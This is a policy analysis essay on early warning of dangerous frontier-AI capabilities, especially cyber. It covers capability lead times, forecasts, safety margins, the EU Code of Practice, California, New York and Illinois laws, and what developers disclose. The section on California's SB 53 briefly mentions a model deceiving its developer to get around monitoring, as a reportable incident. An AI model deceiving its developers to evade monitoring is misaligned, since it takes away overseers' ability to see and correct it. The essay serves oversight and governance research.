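Fine-tuning offers a partial solution. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models. In some cases, they could use this to predict whether models with up to four times the training compute would have the ability. At 9x growth a year, that is up to 7.6 months of warning. They tested the method on ordinary language and mathematics benchmarks, so how well it would predict an ability such as carrying out a long cyberattack is uncertain.

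A developer can also allow for jumps by adding a margin J, the largest jump above the trend that it wants to be protected against:

B ≥ v × (T + R) + J

Protection against another jump like Mythos Preview's, worth about five months of growth on Anthropic's index, would extend a 15-month buffer to 20 months.

### Would these measures have warned anyone in 2026?

OpenAI's highest cyber classification rose from High to Critical in just under seven months, less than the nine months that safeguards take in the earlier examples. GPT-5.3-Codex, launched on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber, which its system card describes as a precaution. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level.

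When High was reached, OpenAI and outsiders could tell from the level alone that Critical might be next, but not how long they had. Seven months is about 1.5 doublings at the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated in February. Someone who knew that distance but still assumed an 8-month doubling time would have expected Critical in about a year. An up-to-date speed estimate would have moved that expected date almost five months earlier.

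But nobody could have known in February how far away Critical was. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI had no published scale connecting the two. A report on speed would have been a reason to start preparing sooner, but nobody could have estimated a date from it without knowing the headroom. On 7 August, 25 days before the classification, OpenAI said publicly that it could not rule out Critical for Astra.

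Forecasters also underestimated the pace. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Panellists predicted the longest METR time horizon, at 80% reliability, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best result when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

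The experts' median implies a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's long-run trend since 2019. The table shows when the best result would have reached 3.1 hours if growth had started from 1.5 hours on the day the survey opened.

| Assumed doubling time | Expected date for 3.1 hours |
|---|---|
| 7 months (implied by the experts' median) | Early December 2026 |
| 131 days (METR's trend since 2023) | Early September 2026 |
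| 89 days (METR's trend since 2024) | Late July 2026 |

A forecast based on the recent speed would have been closer than one based on the long-run speed, but still off by at least two and a half months, partly because the model already existed. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally since February and had announced it two weeks before the survey opened, so the panel was partly forecasting when METR would publish a measurement. A prompt report of the model's level would have helped the panellists more than a better estimate of the growth rate.

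The experts might also have benefited from comparing their own forecasts. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, and the median expert expected a model to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes only 1.2 doublings, so the two medians together imply that growth would slow from one doubling every seven months to one every two and a half years or more. Some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but calculating a lead time from speed and headroom would have made that assumption explicit.

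Mythos Preview's cyber ability is the hardest case because a developer could have watched general progress carefully and still missed the jump. The outside analysis *How good is Mythos?* put the model one to two months ahead of trend on Epoch's general index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put the model seven months ahead of the cyber trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of that trend.

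The earlier analysis's estimate of a three-week cyber lead drew partly on tests that were close to their ceiling. In that analysis, the strongest evidence against a large jump was CyberGym, a benchmark of known software flaws, because Mythos Preview scored only slightly higher on it than GPT-5.5. Epoch suspects that models had essentially reached the top of that benchmark. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger and completed AISI's Cooling Tower network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done.

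Epoch's seven-month figure applies mainly to exploiting known flaws, and the evidence is weaker for finding new ones. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but they were also spending far more on the search. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. A growth-rate alarm based on the number of flaws found would have counted the increased spending as increased ability.

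Cyber skills had also grown faster than expected in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey from that year in which scores on the hacking benchmark Cybench rose faster than the combined forecast, while some participants expected more progress on RE-Bench than occurred. A cyber-specific speed report would therefore have given some reason for a larger buffer before Mythos Preview, but it could not have predicted a seven-month jump in a single model. A developer with tests every six months and a buffer of 15 months' growth could have had as little as two months left after such a jump. To be sure of nine months, it would have needed a buffer of 22 months, or 28 to cover the upper end of Epoch's range.

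## Who has to report speed or headroom, and what follows from an alarm?

A developer that follows the European Union's code of practice has to estimate when its models will pass their next danger level, and it sends that estimate to a regulator. California's law has no such requirement, and New York and Illinois took most of their own laws from it. All of these rules let a developer keep its headroom and rate of progress from the public.

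The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced general-purpose models on the European market. The underlying legal duties took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers, such as requesting information or recalling a model, were to start a year later.

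### The forecast in the EU Code

A developer that signs the Code divides each major risk into tiers, which work like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The developer estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

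This estimate is a lead time. A developer whose models have reached the second of three cyber tiers might estimate a 10% chance of reaching the third by March, 50% by September and 90% by the following June. The Code doesn't require developers to report headroom or speed separately, but the developer could hardly defend those dates without discussing both. The estimate also covers any model the developer will "have", including one it never sells.

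The forecast is part of the developer's safety framework, which the developer must keep up to date and reassess at least every 12 months. That is a long interval, given that OpenAI's cyber classification can go from High to Critical in seven months. The developer must reassess sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer fits the risks, for example because a model is likely to develop materially different capabilities. A sudden speedup should count as such a reason, but the developer decides whether it does.

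The Code also requires a safety margin, its version of a safety buffer, but sets no minimum size for it. The margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer that underestimated its last three models should therefore leave a larger margin for the next one.

Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies. These can be dates, amounts of training compute, stages of development, or changes in the computing power and tools available to a model in use. A developer could set a trigger for new tools or longer reasoning, which Anthropic's fourfold rule missed, but it could also choose triggers that rarely go off.

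Under the Code, a developer that can reasonably foresee that a risk will "soon" stop being acceptable must act before it goes any further with the model. It must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and assess the risk again. This comes closer to a binding early warning than anything in the American laws. But the Code doesn't define "soon", and a developer may take it to mean weeks even if its safeguards take nine months to build.

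### Who sees the forecast

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets the whole framework within five business days of the developer's final approval, and a Model Report by the time a model goes on the market. In the report, the developer explains its safety margins, states what would invalidate its conclusions, and describes how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. The developer usually updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

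The public gets less, because a developer publishes summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must describe the assessment results in general terms. The summary of a framework doesn't have to include the forecast.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* praises the Code for making companies decide in advance which levels of capability are unacceptable, instead of using their discretion around the time of release. This is an improvement, but the developer still defines the tiers. If it spaces them widely, it can truthfully forecast that the next tier is years away while its models become much more dangerous within the current one.

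Sending a forecast to a regulator also helps only if somebody there can judge it. In July 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter wrote that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier and working out what they meant for the Office. In the same statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, they recommended creating a foresight unit and expanding the AI safety unit to 100 staff.

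### What the American states require

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must explain how they define and assess their thresholds. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk, such as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They don't have to say how close the model came to a threshold or when a later model might cross it.

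A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reaching an alert threshold does not count as one. Most of the incidents the law lists involve harm, such as deaths after a developer loses control of a model. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer has to report that even if nobody has been hurt.

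California does better than the EU on models that a company uses only internally. The EU requires a Model Report only when a model goes on the market. In California, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The public cannot request these summaries, and the office must limit access to staff who need them.

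The duty to comply with a published framework may matter more for early warning than any of these reports. If a developer's framework promises a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, the developer breaks the law by skipping one. A promise to test "regularly" is much harder to break, so the law gives developers a reason to be vague. A developer can also drop an exact rule if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

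Illinois added an outside check with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Developers must have an independent auditor review their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the rest of the law as closely following the Californian and New York laws. An auditor could check whether a developer responded to an alert as it had promised in its framework, but only if the framework sets an alert threshold.

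New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that developers will have 72 hours to disclose an incident, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules. That office might eventually ask for more than incident reports. The final act does not require audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

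Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that all three laws apply to developers based outside the state if people in the state can use their models. A large developer will therefore face both New York's deadline and Illinois's audit, wherever it is based.

### Why the laws count operations

The laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold is 10^26, and New York and Illinois follow California's definition. According to MultiState, New York's original bill also required training to cost more than $100 million, but lawmakers removed that condition.

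These thresholds are counts of raw operations, so they don't account for better training methods. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, using methods three times as efficient as the old ones. Matching it with the old methods would have taken 2.4 × 10^26 operations. The model's effective compute is well above California's threshold, but the law doesn't cover it because its raw count is below.

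The gap widens every year as methods improve. If they improve threefold a year, then after about two years a developer can use only 10^25 operations to match a model trained with 10^26. At sixfold a year, this takes 15 months.

A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. The chairs drafted the EU chapter for about 5 to 15 developers and warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, giving developers a quick way to contest the presumption, or considering capability as well as compute.

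California's count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model with 7 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning exceeds the state's threshold, whereas the measure in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy would have left out the reinforcement learning. Neither measure counts the computing power that a model uses after training.

Raw operations are a simpler measure than effective compute, and probably still a better one for deciding which companies must write a framework. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition, and must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Developers plan their raw compute in advance, but they can measure effective compute from performance only once a model exists, and the result depends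 on the fitted curve. A count of raw operations can't serve as an early warning, though, because it doesn't measure how quickly a developer's models are becoming more dangerous once they are over the threshold.

### What companies disclose about being close

In version 1.0 of its framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it was exploring policies for alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model met an evaluation threshold, which a model would meet before reaching a Critical Capability Level (CCL). It also planned to forecast when its models would reach CCLs.

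In version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, Google DeepMind aims to notify governments much later, when a model has reached a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. It may share test results and plans for safeguards. None of the alerts Google has announced so far would have led to a notice under this rule, since Google judged that no model had reached a CCL. Google also removed the plan to forecast CCLs from the framework.

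Google announced its cyber and CBRN alerts publicly, which is more than its own rule requires. But it hasn't published the alert thresholds.

OpenAI has mostly disclosed categories. Even when it warned in August that it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, it gave no measure of how far the model was from that threshold or how fast capabilities were growing.

Anthropic has published the most about speed, through the slope ratio and its later updates, but has been less open about headroom. In the public version of its August Risk Report, it stated which side of the AI research threshold it thought it was on, but did not disclose that its private central estimate was, by Brinsa's account, very close to the threshold. It later gave a much plainer warning in its share prospectus.

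### Reporting distance, trend and forecast

Researchers have proposed parts of a better report. METR (2025) published a sample framework for companies that follow the EU Code, and it includes a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers. Anterola and colleagues want developers to use a common alarm for the speed of progress. A developer could combine these ideas by publishing its headroom, recent growth and forecast next to each classification.

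Suppose that, in its cyber entry, the best model is about 12 index points below the threshold (plausible range 6 to 18) and models gain about 15 points a year (range 12 to 20). The lead time is then about ten months, but it could be under four months if the gap is 6 points and models gain 20 a year, or 18 months if the gap is 18 points and they gain 12 a year.

Critics could fairly call this false precision. The range is wide, and it would be wider if it honestly reflected how poorly index points measure the danger of a real attack. Many readers would remember only "ten months". They might trust the next forecast less if the model crossed the threshold in five months, or conclude that the danger was exaggerated if it took two years.

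But a wide range can still be enough to make a decision. If safeguards take nine months to build, this developer should start now, because the central estimate leaves almost no spare time and the low one leaves far too little time. The developer couldn't have learned that from a report that said only "below". Publishing each forecast next to the previous ones would also show whether the developer tends to be too optimistic, which the EU Code already treats as relevant to the size of the margin. If nobody can put the threshold on a scale, as with OpenAI's High and Critical, the developer should say so instead of inventing a distance.

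Another objection is that the figures could help rivals and spy agencies. A rival that learns how fast a company is improving may race harder, and a spy agency may learn whose model weights to steal. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions on similar grounds.

This argument is much stronger for methods than for results. The details of a biological test or a training technique could help someone directly, while "six to twelve months from the threshold" reveals little about how to reach it. It does reveal that a company is ahead, but developers advertise that whenever they release a model. Developers could give regulators the full figures and the public a broad range. A regulator could also publish a combined forecast for all developers, although with so few companies, readers might guess whose model was closest.

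Companies may also fear publishing a forecast that turns out to be wrong. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements a developer made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. An honest forecast that states its uncertainties should qualify for this exemption.

The hardest problem is that people stop paying attention to warnings, especially ones that stay on as long as Google's cyber alert. If every developer reported that several thresholds were close, officials would soon treat the reports as routine and could miss a real change.

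Numbers help a little here, because a drop in lead time from 14 months to 6 is news, unlike a repeated "alert threshold reached". But a falling number is also easy to ignore if nobody has to act on it.

### An owner, a deadline and a response

An alarm is most useful when a specific person has to act on it by a specific date, in a way the developer agreed beforehand. If no one is responsible for responding, everyone can assume that someone else is. A deadline matters because the warning becomes less useful every week. If the developer chooses its response only after the alarm, a valuable model will be nearly ready for release, which makes it hard to think clearly about a delay.

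The EU Code assigns responsibility clearly. It asks developers to make senior managers, such as the head of research, responsible for the risks their own work creates, and to have another executive, who doesn't run research or products, monitor the process. This division is sensible because the head of research can slow a project down but has reasons not to. Google says in version 3.1 that it has clearly allocated responsibilities, but it doesn't name who must respond to an alert.

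Some companies leave the response open too. The Future of Life Institute (2025), comparing how developers govern risk, found that xAI's framework does not explicitly define how the company decides whether to deploy a model. xAI argues in the framework that a model's benefits may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. They may sometimes do so, but a company that weighs the benefits only after seeing the result can use them to dismiss any alarm.

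The table compares several schemes. Its California row covers incidents, since the state has no alarm for capability.

| Scheme | Owner | Deadline | Response fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourfold trigger (version 2.2, replaced in February 2026) | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | Aim of about a month for the assessment and decision | Full assessment, then stronger safeguards if Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold |
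| Google DeepMind's alert threshold (version 3.1, April 2026) | Nobody named | None | A response plan, which Google writes after the alert |
| Anthropic's slope ratio (April 2026) | Responsible Scaling Officer | None | None beyond investigation |
| EU Code forecast (July 2025) | Senior managers whom the developer chooses | Five business days to send an approved framework to the AI Office, none for acting on a short forecast | Safeguards and other measures before proceeding, if the risk will "soon" be unacceptable |
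| California incident reports (September 2025) | The developer, then the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | The office reviews the report |

Anthropic has abandoned the most complete scheme in the table. Its fourfold trigger had real faults, but it was clear who had to decide, roughly by when, and what would happen if the evidence was inconclusive. The slope ratio detected a change that the old trigger might have missed, but Anthropic had no agreed next step for responding to that change.

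A developer could tie the newer measurements to required actions, as the old trigger was. For example, it could promise that if the low end of its estimated lead time for cyber falls below nine months, the head of security will start building the next safeguards within two weeks, and an executive outside research will report to the board within a month. If the low end falls below three months, the developer would stop giving more people access to its best model until the safeguards were ready.

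The first step wastes little if the alarm is false, because the developer will probably need those safeguards eventually, so it can act on weak evidence. Restricting a model is much more expensive, so it makes sense to do that only when the lead time is shorter. The developer would still have an incentive to report a lead time of nine and a half months instead of eight and a half, and an outside auditor would need to see the underlying figures to catch this.
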